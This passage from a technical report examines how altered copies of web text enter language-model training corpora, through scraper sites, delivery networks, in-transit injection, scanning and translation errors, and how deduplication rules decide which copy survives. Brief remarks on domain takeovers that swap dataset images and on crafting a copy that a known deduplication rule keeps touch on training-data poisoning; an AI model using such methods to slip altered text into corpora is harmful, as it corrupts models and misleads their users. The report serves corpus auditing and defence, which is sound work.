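The display of a stored page can change too. Perma.cc's copy of the tweet looked different in 2026 than it had in 2019. Nelson attributes this to improvements in the software that displays stored pages, since the stored files had surely not changed.

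Archives could avoid most of these losses by exchanging the original WARC files, but they rarely do, and Nelson suspects that archive.today never kept them. A corpus builder who crawls an archive's public pages gets whatever its display software produces that day, rather than the response that the original website sent, which is stored in the WARC files.

### Scraper sites and aggregators

Scraper sites copy articles to earn advertising revenue, and having a chatbot rewrite them is now the cheapest way to disguise the copies. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 49 websites that published AI-generated articles. One of them, BestBudgetUSA.com, appeared mainly to summarise or rewrite articles from CNN.

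Later that year, another NewsGuard report, *Plagiarism-Bot?* (Brewster, Wang and Palmer, 2023), identified 37 websites that used chatbots to rewrite articles from outlets including CNN, The New York Times and Reuters. The sites had rewritten thousands of articles without crediting the sources. Some of the sites appeared to run without human involvement, according to Gizmodo.

Content farms that used AI chatbots to copy stories often rewrote them only in part. Their versions contained text, photos and quotations identical to those in the originals, according to The Star's *AI chatbots help web content farms copy work from top publishers* (2023). A partial rewrite is harder to recognise as altered than a complete one, because a reader who checks a quotation and finds that it matches the original may then trust the sentences around it, which a chatbot could have reworded.

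NewsGuard recognised many of these sites by chatbot error messages they had published by mistake. A site whose owner removed such messages would have been much harder to find, so 37 is a minimum. It is a count of websites, and does not show how many articles gained errors in the rewriting.

NewsGuard (2026) tracks more than 3,000 "AI content farms", some of which exist to spread propaganda. This figure includes sites that publish AI-generated news whether or not they copied it, so the increase from the earlier count of 37 does not measure the growth of rewriting.

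Aggregators can give such copies a wider audience. After a ghostwriter, Brian Penny, pointed out some examples, 404 Media reported that Google News had carried articles that appeared to be AI-generated. A crawler that follows an aggregator's links may reach the rewritten article but not the journalist's original.

Some aggregators alter headlines. In December 2025 The Verge reported that Google was testing AI-written headlines in Discover, its news feed for phones. One falsely stated that Valve had revealed the price of its Steam Machine, a games console. The original Ars Technica headline had only warned readers not to expect it to be priced like other consoles. Discover's feeds are personalized and shown inside an app, so few of these headlines are likely to reach a web crawler. An aggregator that did the same on public pages would add false headlines to crawls under the names of real publications.

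Corrections are easy to lose because authors usually make them after the redistributor has copied the text. Davis (2012), in *The Persistence of Error*, searched for copies of retracted scientific articles on websites other than the publishers' own and found 321, of which only 15 included a retraction notice. Most of the copies were the publisher's version, so their wording was probably intact even though the notice was usually missing.

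The same problem is worse for rewritten news stories. If a newspaper corrects a casualty figure in the afternoon, a site that rewrote the story in the morning will still have the old figure. Without a credit or a link, neither a reader nor a program can easily get from the rewritten story to the correction.

### Delivery networks

Many websites deliver their pages through a content delivery network, a company whose servers hold copies of the pages and send them to visitors. These companies can change a page before it reaches a crawler. Internet providers can too, and some have inserted advertisements into pages in transit.

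Cloudflare, one of the largest content delivery networks, introduced a feature called Markdown for Agents in February 2026. Markdown is plain text with simple symbols for headings, links and lists. If a site's owner turns the feature on, a program can request a page in Markdown, and Cloudflare converts the HTML and sends the result. AI systems then have much less code to process.

When a delivery network converts a page from HTML to Markdown, it takes over the text extraction that the corpus builder would otherwise do. Tables are at risk, since all three extractors that Li and colleagues compared had trouble with them. If a table comes out wrong, a builder who has only the Markdown can't try a different extractor without fetching the page again, and by then the page may have changed. The site owner has agreed to the conversion, though, and crawlers still get the HTML unless they ask for Markdown.

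Another Cloudflare tool, AI Labyrinth, deliberately gives some crawlers text that the site's author never wrote. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's rules, it can lead the crawler through a series of AI-generated pages instead of blocking it. Cloudflare says it bases these pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, but a corpus builder who relies on the web address to identify the author will still attribute the text to the wrong one.

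### Scanning and translation errors

A scanned page of the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues found that, by 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

The faulty scan may have had little influence on the later papers. Those from 2017 and 2019 came from Iran, and a mistranslation from Farsi explains their error without any link to the scan. Machine translation now produces a large amount of web text, so such errors have many more chances to occur.

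Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They gave each model passages from the papers that contained the phrase and checked whether it continued with the nonsense phrase or a sensible one. GPT-3 reproduced the error, as did the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not.

The evidence that the phrase came through Common Crawl is reasonable but indirect. GPT-3 was trained on Common Crawl and the two older models were not, but GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise a greater number of rare phrases. The test cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from the scan, the later papers or copies of either.

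Results from the same test on current models would be harder to interpret. News reports about the error have put the phrase on many more web pages, most of which explain that it is nonsense. A new model that recognises the phrase may have learned it from those reports.

### Re-uploaded datasets

People redistribute whole datasets as well as single pages. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) examined medical image datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where any user can upload data. It found duplicates, vague licences and missing documentation, and many datasets had no permanent identifier for tracing a copy to its source. The study covers images rather than text, and it mainly documents the loss of information about the images, not changes to them.

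Missing documentation can make unaltered data misleading. One widely copied collection of chest X-rays comes from children aged one to five. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021), a review of AI systems for detecting COVID-19, found that many developers had used these X-rays as examples of patients without the disease, often without mentioning the children's ages. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a system can score well by learning to tell adults from children.

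A text dataset can lose its documentation in the same way. If a user re-uploads the files without the original description, which identifies some documents as machine translations, the next corpus builder may mistake those translations for the authors' own words.

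## How common are altered copies?

Measuring the share of passages in a training corpus that are altered copies would require comparing passages from the corpus with the authors' versions. Trokhymovych and colleagues made such a comparison for one redistributor, Ruwiki, and found that its editors had changed 1.75% of the articles. But Ruwiki is a politically motivated fork, so it is a poor guide to the average website. Duplicate counts don't help much either. Olmo 3's builders removed three quarters of their filtered documents as duplicates or near-duplicates, so copying is very common, but that count combines identical copies with altered ones.

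Researchers have measured how often the file at a given web address changes, how often pages change on the way to a reader, how quotations change as people repeat them, and how many sentences on the web exist in more than one language. None of these measurements is a rate of altered copies in a corpus, though some suggest which causes of alteration are likely to be common or rare.

### Images that changed at their own address

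Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, lists 3.3 million image addresses with captions. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 downloads and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but 1.8 million of them (62%) no longer matched the original file. The comparison used cryptographic hashes, so it also counted images that a website had only recompressed and that look the same as before.

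Carlini and colleagues used another method for LAION-400M, a 2021 list of about 400 million images, because its makers had saved an embedding of each image instead of the original file. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed here by a model called CLIP so that similar images get similar numbers. The researchers computed new embeddings and counted an image as modified if the similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Five months after the dataset's release, they found 175 million modified images. Of the 5.6 million domains in the dataset, 4.1 million hosted at least one.

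Four months later the count had risen by only 8 million, to 183 million. At the earlier pace it would have risen by about 140 million. Much of the first figure may therefore come from one-off differences, such as resizing, or from sites that keep changing the same images.

An embedding is less sensitive than a hash to harmless re-encoding, but an attacker who knows the method can alter an image while keeping its embedding almost the same.

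Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of an attack, namely domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found one among the domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions, where a speculator had bought the domain and returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and none appeared malicious. They could have missed a rare attack, but most of the changes were clearly harmless.

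These figures concern images and content drift, mostly under the same owners, so they can't be used as a rate of altered text. Choosing between the two methods would be just as hard for text, because a hash flags every trivial edit and a similarity score can miss a deleted "not".

### Pages that changed on the way

An unencrypted web page crosses several companies' networks as readable packets, and any of these companies can alter it. One way is to install a device that edits packets as they pass. Nakibly, Schcolnik and Rubin (2016), in *Website-Targeted False Content Injection by Network Operators*, describe another, in which the operator leaves the real packets unchanged and tries to get forged packets to the reader first.

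The operator's equipment detects a request and sends a forged reply that appears to come from the website. Each packet carries a sequence number that gives its place in the stream. The reader's computer keeps the first data to arrive for each number and discards the rest as repeats. The forged reply usually states its own length, so the computer also ignores any part of the real reply beyond that length. Forged replies have a head start because the request still has to reach the real server, and they arrived first in 68% of the cases that Nakibly and colleagues recorded.

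Researchers monitored 129 million sessions of unencrypted web traffic at three universities and one company. They searched for pairs of packets with the same position in the stream but different contents, and found about 400 injections meant to alter web content, or roughly one per 320,000 sessions. Most of the injected sessions went to servers in China, which received about 2% of the traffic, so the rate for those sites was probably closer to one in several thousand.

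In every case that Nakibly and colleagues could trace, the forged packet came from the network that hosted the website, not from the reader's internet provider, so a crawler on another continent would be exposed too. The injection would be hard to prove afterwards, because the injections usually stopped within three days and the researchers could not reproduce any of them.

Readers' own internet providers have altered pages as well. For *Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires*, Reis, Gribble and colleagues put a test page online in July 2007 with a "web tripwire", a script that compared the HTML the browser received with the HTML the server had sent. Visitors came mainly from the technology news sites Slashdot and Digg, and the script detected changes at 657 of their 50,171 internet addresses (1.3%).

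About 70% of the changes came from the visitors' own software, mostly pop-up and advertisement blockers, which a crawler would not normally run. Providers appeared to have changed the page deliberately for 46 addresses, or 0.09%. These are minimum figures, because the tripwire could not detect equipment that altered other pages but not this one.

Most of the inserted material was code, which text extraction would normally discard. But one personal firewall put code into the visible text of other people's websites. It added pop-up blocking code to the pages its users opened, including the frame in which they typed comments, and the code was then posted with the comment. Reis and colleagues found the string "_popupControl()" 28 times in MySpace blogs and comments, and on more than 20 forums. A crawler that later fetched those pages would have received the inserted code because it was stored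 on the server as part of the comment.

Open proxies, servers that relay web requests for anyone, alter pages much more often. People use them to get around blocks, and a scraper banned by a website could do the same. In 2017, Tsirantonakis, Ilia and colleagues requested their own test pages through publicly listed proxies for *A Large-scale Analysis of Content Modification by Open HTTP Proxies*. They found that 38% of the proxies changed something and about 5% did so maliciously, mostly to add advertisements or collect information about the user.

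Many of the changes that open proxies make to pages are harmless failures. In *An Extensive Evaluation of the Internet's Open Proxies*, Mani, Vaidya and colleagues (2018) found that 10.5% of requests for a web page returned unexpected content. They then inspected one day's 169 unexpected pages by hand. About 72% were error messages, and 16.6% were malicious, or 2.2% of that day's requests. In one of the stranger results, a requested script came back as little more than the words "Pop Here" repeated many times, probably because someone had misconfigured the proxy.

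The largest of these studies, *Free Proxies Unmasked* (Mehanna, Rudametkin and colleagues, 2024), tested about 640,000 listed proxies every day for 30 months, until late 2023. Only 34.5% ever worked. Of the working proxies, 16,923, or nearly 8%, returned altered content at least once. The test page was a short string of characters, and the researchers counted any difference as an alteration without checking what it was.

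These percentages are shares of proxies and requests, not of documents. A crawler that connects directly to websites doesn't use open proxies, so the figures matter only for datasets collected through such proxies.

### How far encryption has reduced the exposure

HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's transfer protocol, prevents both kinds of interference by network operators. An operator without the encryption keys can't read the page, and the receiving computer rejects any packet the operator changes or forges. This protection works only if the crawler checks the server's certificate, which proves that the server belongs to the domain.

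When Nakibly and colleagues did their work, a large part of the web was still unencrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS carried about 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020, with little change since. Much of the rest is traffic to private addresses such as office intranets, which a public crawler can't reach.

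Crawlers encounter more unencrypted pages than people do. Vaughan's *Observations and Measurements of HTTP/2 During Large-Scale Web Crawls* gives protocol counts for Common Crawl's January 2025 crawl. About 3.5 billion fetches got a response, of which 3.12 billion used encryption and the other 11% did not. But the crawl contains only 3.0 billion pages, so about half a billion responses must have been something other than pages, such as errors or redirects. Many unencrypted addresses redirect to an encrypted one, so the unencrypted share of stored pages is probably well below 11%.

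Newer figures from Cloudflare are similar. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 88.3% of automated requests used HTTPS, compared with 98.9% of human ones. The gap is probably due to crawlers visiting many small sites that people rarely visit. Common Crawl's *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) mentions parish councils, small businesses and personal blogs, which tend to adopt new protocols years late.

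Roughly one page in 10,000 may now be altered in transit, and most of the alterations would be code that text extraction removes. This estimate assumes that 11% of pages arrive unencrypted and that operators alter 0.09% of those, the rate at which Reis and colleagues saw providers change the team's page. The 0.09% describes home and office connections in 2007, so the estimate is only a guess at the order of magnitude. The risk was several times higher for pages crawled in 2015, and a corpus that includes old crawls still contains those pages.

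Corpus builders can check whether each recent page was encrypted in transit. The header of a 2025 capture that Vaughan reproduces records the encryption version used, so a builder could flag every page that arrived unencrypted.

Encryption does not stop a redistributor from altering a text before serving it. A scraper site can get a valid certificate for its own domain and deliver a falsified article over a secure connection, because the certificate confirms only who operates the domain.

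### Quotations that change as people repeat them

Quotations are a useful test of copying because people who repeat them are supposed to keep the wording. In *Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle*, Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2009) tracked quoted phrases through 90 million articles from 1.6 million news sites and blogs over three months. Many quotations circulated in several wordings, so the researchers had to write software to group the variants before they could count the quotations.

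Simmons, Adamic and Adar (2011) found in *Memes Online* that changes to quoted text were frequent, and that their likelihood depended on the authority of the source and the type of site that copied it. This is some of the best evidence that alteration rates differ between redistributors, so a single average for the whole web would hide much of this variation.

Social media users change text more freely. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues examined messages that Facebook users had copied from one another. More than 470,000 people posted one statement about health care in exactly the same words. Someone added "thinks that" at the front so that the statement followed on from the user's name, and about 60,000 people copied that version. Across thousands of such messages, versions further apart in the chain of copying differed more in wording, as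 expected if each person worked from the previous copy.

These studies cover alterations only to short phrases that became popular enough to track. Reporters trim quotations to fit a sentence, and Facebook users edited messages as they passed them on. Software that copies a whole article doesn't need to do either, so the alteration rate for quotations is probably higher than the rate for mirror sites. It is probably lower than the rate for sites that rewrite everything.

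### Text that exists in several languages

A translation changes every word, so one made by a redistributor is always an altered copy. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the web exists in more than one language. They started with sentence pairs that earlier researchers had extracted from 32 Common Crawl snapshots. Those researchers had used software to compute an embedding for each sentence that depends on its meaning rather than its language, then pair sentences with close embeddings. Thompson and colleagues joined the pairs into groups, so that "hello", "hola" and "olá" became one group of three. The groups contain 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

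The researchers found that 9.4% of the unique English sentences in the snapshots had at least one translation, as did 17.5% of the French ones. Both figures include originals as well as translations, because the method cannot show which sentence came first. The share of English sentences that are translations must therefore be below 9.4%, unless the matching missed many pairs.

In the study's collection, 57.1% of sentences belong to groups of translations in three or more languages. This is not the machine-translated share of the web, because the collection includes only sentences that have a translation.

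The evidence for machine translation is indirect but fairly strong. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences found in two languages and 68.3 for those found in eight or more, and the decline appeared in all eight language pairs tested. People who pay for human translation rarely order eight languages at low quality. The researchers also looked up 100 short English sentences found in many languages, and most came from articles that took little effort to write, such as tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers wrote these articles in English and translated them in bulk to earn advertising revenue.

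Smaller languages are much more affected. In the ten languages with the least text in the collection, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages. A model trained on such a language may learn much of its grammar from the output of older translation software.

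Many of these translations may come from plug-ins that website owners install, rather than from redistributors. The ParaCrawl team, which built another collection of translated web text, told the researchers that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins removed most of its material in smaller languages. An owner who installs such a plug-in publishes both the original and the translation. Even a poor translation of this kind is an altered copy only if the owner copied the original text from someone else.

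The snapshots date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made fluent translation almost free. The translated share is probably higher today, and low quality is likely to be a less reliable sign of translation in newer text.

### A study that would measure the rate

A matched-copy audit would compare passages from a corpus with the versions their authors released. It would need an open corpus whose builders kept each document's URL, fetch time and, ideally, HTML.

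The auditors would first draw passages at random and search for the author's version of each in journals, preprint servers, newspaper archives, government publications and wikis, especially those that keep dated versions. They would keep passages fetched from the author's own site in the sample, since the aim is to estimate the altered share of the whole corpus. They should also report the altered share of copies. If a fifth of all passages are copies and a tenth of those are altered, the rate is 2% for the corpus and 10% among copies.

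They would then fetch each copy's address several times, from different countries and over several months. This helps explain a difference, though it can't recover what the server returned on the day of the crawl.

| What the auditors find | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The stored copy and all new fetches share the same difference from the author's version | The redistributor changed the text |
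| The stored copy matches an earlier dated version by the author | The author revised the text later |
| Fetches from two countries at the same hour differ | The host inserts text by location |
| Fetches from one place differ from month to month | Content drift |
| Only the unencrypted fetch differs | A network operator changed the page |
| The stored HTML matches the author's version, but the training text does not | The corpus builder's software changed it |

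Two reviewers would classify each remaining difference by form, such as insertion or omission, and by whether it changes the meaning, so that a missing footer doesn't count the same as a missing "not".

Sampling only the raw crawl would waste most of this effort. Olmo 3's pipeline discarded about 96% of the documents in its starting pool, so of 3,000 passages drawn from that pool, only about 115 would come from documents it kept. The auditors should draw most of their passages from the finished corpus, and a smaller number from the raw crawl to see whether filtering removes altered copies. They should also weight each passage by how often it appears in training, so that an altered sentence counts three times if the builder repeats its document three times.

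The number of matched pairs needed follows from the standard formula for estimating a proportion, n = z²p(1 − p)/d². Here p is the expected rate, d is the acceptable error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a 2% rate to within half a percentage point:

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

This calculation assumes that passages are independent, but passages from the same website are not, because a site that alters one article probably alters others. If the sample has ten passages per site and the correlation between passages from the same site is 0.1, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 5,700 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, one reviewer would need about 950 hours, which is feasible for a research group.

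When so few passages are altered, small classification errors can greatly distort the estimate. If the reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the unaltered passages as altered, a true rate of 2% will be measured as almost 3%, an error about twice the intended margin. A larger sample would not fix this, so the auditors would need to test their reviewers on passages already known to be altered or unaltered.

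The hardest part would be finding the authors' versions. If the auditors can find one for only 30% of passages, they will have to draw about 19,000 passages to get 5,700 pairs. They also won't know how many of the other 70% are altered, and these probably include many texts whose originals have disappeared. If 2% of the matched passages are altered, the rate for the whole corpus could be anywhere from 0.6%, if none of the unmatched passages are altered, to 70.6%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is so wide that a better search for originals would improve the estimate far more than extra pairs.

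## Does deduplication remove altered copies, and which copy survives?

Deduplication deletes all but one of a set of identical or nearly identical documents. It is usually the only stage of corpus building that compares an altered copy with its original. It removes many altered copies, but it can also delete the original and keep an altered copy, because the software has no information about which version the author released.

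Builders adopted deduplication because repeated text wastes computing time and models tend to memorise it, not because they wanted to remove altered copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that C4, a widely used web corpus, contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages ten times less often. These benefits are much the same whichever copy survives.

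### Exact hashing

The cheapest method is to compute a hash of each document's text and keep one document per hash. The builders of *Olmo 3* did this first within each of 104 Common Crawl releases and then across all of them. The pass within releases removed 24% of the documents and the pass across them another 43%, which left 12.7 billion of 38.7 billion. (The report gives the total as 66% in one place and 67% in another.)

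A crawl rarely stores the same address twice, so the 24% probably consists mostly of text that appeared at several addresses, on one site or on many. The 43% also includes pages that had not changed between crawls. Neither figure counts altered copies, because an altered copy and its original have different hashes and exact hashing never matches them. If a crawl contains ten identical copies of a falsified article, exact hashing removes nine and keeps one.

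At this stage, the Olmo 3 team chose arbitrarily which copy to keep. The wording is the same whichever copy survives, but if the survivor comes from a mirror, the corpus keeps the mirror's address and loses the record of the author's own page.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

To find documents that are similar but not identical, builders split each one into short overlapping sequences, often of five words. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

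J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number found in either. Computing this for every pair is impossible at scale, since 12.7 billion documents form about 80 billion billion pairs.

MinHash estimates J from short signatures. A hash function assigns each sequence a number that is effectively random, and the software records only the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents record the same number only if they share that sequence, so the chance of a match is J. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.

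The software then cuts each signature into bands, for example 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all the numbers in at least one band agree. It can find such pairs by sorting the documents by each band in turn, without comparing every pair. With b bands of r numbers, one band agrees with probability J^r, so the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

This probability rises steeply with J. With 14 bands of 8, it is about 5% when J is 0.5 and 77% when J is 0.75.

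### What happens to a 1,000-word article

A 1,000-word article has 996 distinct five-word sequences if none occurs twice. Replacing one word in the middle changes the five sequences that contain it, so the two versions share 991 of the 1,001 sequences found in either. Inserting a 60-word advertisement instead breaks the four sequences that span the insertion point and adds 64 new ones, so the versions share 992 of 1,060.

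| Change to the copy | J | Chance that MinHash pairs it with the original |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 0.99 | Almost 100% |
| 60-word advertisement inserted | 0.94 | Almost 100% |
| 250 words inserted in one place | 0.79 | 91% |
| Second half cut | 0.50 | 5% |
| Every tenth word replaced | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Whole text paraphrased | 0.3 (assumed) | 0.1% |

Deduplication groups copies containing small falsifications with the original, but keeps rewritten copies as separate documents. Whether a copy is grouped with the original depends more on how the changed words are spread than on how many there are. Inserting 250 words in one block usually leaves the copy in the original's group, while replacing 100 words with synonyms at regular intervals almost always puts it in a different one.

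Copies with the most damaging changes are among the easiest to group. Deleting a single "not" gives a J of 0.99. So does a short edit like Ruwiki's reassignment of the Kherson region to Russia, if the article is long enough. The Ohio and Frankfurt transcripts of one podcast episode have a J of about 0.91, assuming the speech recognition software transcribed the interview identically in both.

Replacing one word lowers the Jaccard similarity (J) more in shorter texts. J falls to 0.80 for a 50-word notice and to 0.52 for a 20-word notice. At 0.52, MinHash pairs the altered copy with the original only about 8% of the time.

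Scanning errors can prevent deduplication from matching two copies that nobody altered. If the software misreads one word in twenty at random, about 77% of the five-word sequences remain intact and J falls to 0.63, so the pair is detected about 30% of the time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes this problem in a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. A clean transcription in modernised spelling and a scan of the same book in its original spelling share so few sequences that MinHash does not match them.

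Many pipelines check the candidates again, which can change the outcome in borderline cases. Olmo 3 used 26 bands of 11 on web pages, which would make the copy with 250 inserted words a candidate about 88% of the time. It then computed J directly for most candidates, using sequences of three tokens. If tokens are treated as words, J for this pair is 0.797, so a cutoff at the target similarity of 0.80 would reject the pair and keep both versions. For academic PDFs, Olmo 3 used looser settings and skipped this check, so it would more probably have removed either the altered copy or the original.

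### Which member of the group survives

J is symmetric, so a high score between an original and a falsified copy shows that they are nearly the same but not which came first. The builder needs a separate rule for which one to keep, and the rules in use differ widely.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) merged existing web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that checks each new release against all earlier ones. The AI company Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion documents. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deduplicated files from public GitHub repositories.

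| Source | What survives | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* (web pages) | The most recently crawled copy | Late changes, including real corrections |
| Alrashed and Orabona | The first copy processed | Whichever corpus the software reads first |
| Yang and colleagues | The first copy in the earliest release | Early versions, including uncorrected ones |
| Kocur | The longest copy | Insertions |
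| Tu and colleagues | About half the group, ranked by repository stars, then creation time, then length | Versions in popular repositories |

Olmo 3's rule works well when an author corrects a page and the crawler returns to it, because the corrected version replaces the old one. But the crawl date shows only when the crawler visited, not when anyone wrote the text. If a mirror copied the page before the correction and the crawler visited the mirror last, the uncorrected version survives. An original that has gone offline gets no new crawl dates, so any copy that stays online will eventually displace it.

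Exact hashing makes this worse because it keeps only one of several identical records. Suppose the crawler fetched an author's unchanged page every year from 2014 to 2024 and an altered copy once, in 2020. If exact hashing keeps one of the author's eleven records at random, there is a six in eleven chance that the record dates from before 2020. The altered copy then counts as the more recent version, although the author's page was still online in 2024.

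In Alrashed and Orabona's method, the "first" copy is the first in a fixed processing order, which makes the result reproducible but is unrelated to publication dates. The method also counts how many of the merged corpora contain a member of each group, and treats a document found in at least two as more likely to be good. This works as a measure of general quality. An Arabic model trained on such documents scored 4.5% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the best single corpus. But the method does not compare wording. If one corpus contains the original and another contains a version with a false casualty figure, the method counts them as agreeing, and the processing order determines which figure the model learns.

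When PUFFER finds near-duplicates, it keeps the one it processed first. If a newspaper's uncorrected story is in the January release and the corrected one is in the March release, PUFFER discards the correction. It labels its index by dataset, so an operator who later discovers a bad source can withdraw that dataset without rebuilding the rest. But if PUFFER had already discarded an original as a duplicate of the withdrawn text, the original would stay missing until someone processed its release again.

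Keeping the longest copy, as Kocur does, is sensible for scanned books and newspapers, where a shorter file may lack pages. Kocur also found few groups of duplicates and removed 418 documents, or 0.225% of the corpus by bytes, many of them repeated uploads of the same scan. On web pages, the same rule would usually keep a copy with advertisements instead of one without. For example, it would keep the Ohio podcast transcript instead of the Frankfurt one, which contains less advertising.

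Grouping can add to this effect by linking documents in chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, many pipelines group all three even when A and C are not very similar. Suppose eight sites copy the article from one another in turn, and each adds another 60-word advertisement in a new place. Every copy has a J of at least 0.93 with the one before it, but the last has a J of only 0.64 with the original. A longest-copy rule would keep the last one, in which almost a third of the words are advertising.

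UltraData-Code's use of repository stars usually favors the original project, since a new fork starts with none. The rule is less likely to keep the original when a popular project has copied and modified a little-known programmer's file. It also keeps half of each group, so if a file exists in ten slightly different versions, five remain in the corpus. Tu and colleagues reduced 7.11 billion cleaned files to 3.98 billion, mostly through this rule.

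None of these rules uses evidence about who wrote the text. A builder could prefer a copy from the publisher's own site or a curated archive, which would be more likely to keep the author's version, but only if the group contains such a copy. Someone who knows the rule in advance could also write a copy so that the rule keeps it.

### Whether the two copies ever meet

A rule about which copy to keep has no effect unless the original and the altered copy are processed together. Olmo 3's builders split the 12.7 billion remaining documents into 32 roughly equal shards before running MinHash, and searched for near-duplicates only within each shard. This removed 24% of the documents (23% according to the main text) and left 9.8 billion.

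*Olmo 3* does not state how the builders assigned documents to the shards. The documentation of their deduplication tool, the Allen Institute for AI's *Duplodocus CLI*, does not answer this either, but it describes an exact hashing stage that sorts documents into bins by the hash of their text. If the MinHash shards followed those bins, near-duplicates would have been assigned to shards effectively at random, because the hashes of their text are unrelated.

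With random assignment, an original and its altered copy land in the same shard only once in 32 times. In the other 31 cases both survive, even if they differ by a single word. Larger groups shrink a little more. A group of k near-duplicates leaves on average

32 × (1 − (31/32)^k)

documents, which is about 8.7 for a group of ten and 31 for a group of a hundred. To reach 24% overall, most of the removals would then have to come from groups with dozens of members or more, such as pages built from one template.

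Other ways of filling the shards would give different results. If each shard covered a span of crawl dates, copies from the same period would be compared with each other, but not with a copy made years later. If the builders had somehow placed similar documents in the same shard, nearly every pair of copies would be compared. The choice of method matters a great deal for altered copies, but the technical report does not say which one was used.

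Splitting deduplication this way is common. According to Zyphra, DCLM, another open web corpus, was deduplicated separately within each of 10 shards, and FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, was deduplicated separately within each Common Crawl release. In FineWeb-Edu, an original crawled only in March would therefore never be compared with an altered copy crawled only in May.

### What passage removal leaves of an altered copy

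MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses a long passage shared by two otherwise different pages. The Olmo 3 team therefore added a third stage that removes repeated passages. They divided the corpus into 56 new shards and built a suffix array for each one. A suffix array is a sorted index of every position in the text, which places identical passages next to each other. The team then marked every passage of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, that appeared more than once in a shard.

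Removing only these passages would leave scraps of text between them, so the builders delete a whole span if it begins and ends with repeated passages and these cover at least 80% of it. This works well for menus and footers, but it has odd effects on an altered copy that reaches this stage in the same shard as its original.

Suppose the 1,000-word article takes up 6,000 bytes and the original keeps its text. This is what remains of each copy:

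| Change to the copy | Repeated share of the copy | What is left of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 99.9% | Nothing |
| 60-word advertisement inserted | 94% | Nothing |
| 300 words inserted in one place | 77% | Only the 300 inserted words |
| Second half cut | 100% | Nothing |
| Every tenth word replaced | 0% | The whole copy |

Passage removal can therefore catch a half-length copy that MinHash usually misses. The result is worst for a copy with a long insertion, because passage removal deletes the article and leaves the inserted text as a document of its own, unless the same insertion appears elsewhere in the shard. The copy with every tenth word replaced again survives whole, because its longest unchanged run is nine words, far short of 500 bytes.

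The table assumes that the original keeps its text, which is uncertain. The main text of *Olmo 3* says that the procedure preserves at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, but gives no rule for choosing which. If the altered copy keeps the shared passages, the original loses them, so a copy of only the first half could leave the original with only its second half. The appendix instead describes removing every occurrence of a repeated passage, in which case an article and its altered copy would both lose the passages they share.

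Such encounters should be rare if documents were also assigned to these shards at random, since any two would have only a 1 in 56 chance of landing in the same shard. They are more likely for a text with many copies.

### What surviving near-duplicates do to a model

A near-duplicate that survives deduplication still affects what a model memorises. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this effect in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated passages of 100 tokens, made altered versions of each, and added them to the training data of four small language models with roughly one to three billion parameters. They then tested how reliably they could tell whether a model had trained on the original passage from the probabilities it assigned to that passage.

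The researchers also trained models on exact repetitions, so they could express the effect of one altered version as a fraction of the effect of one exact copy. With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, an altered version had 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it still had 0.13 to 0.19 of the effect. Insertions reduced the effect less, and a version with ten random tokens added after every twenty original ones had 0.70 of the effect of an exact copy.

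Paraphrases had a much weaker effect, ranging from 0.13 to 0.34. GPT-4o produced the most effective ones, which kept about 73% of the original's tokens. Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives rather than random ones made only a small difference. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorisation depends mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning.

A lightly altered copy therefore strengthens a model's memory of nearly the whole original, including the sentences around a falsified one. A thorough rewrite, which MinHash is most likely to miss, adds little to that memory, though the model may still learn the rewrite's errors. Shilov and colleagues measured memory of the original passage as a whole, so their experiment does not show how a model would answer where two versions conflict, for example if it had read "14 dead" once and "40 dead" three times.

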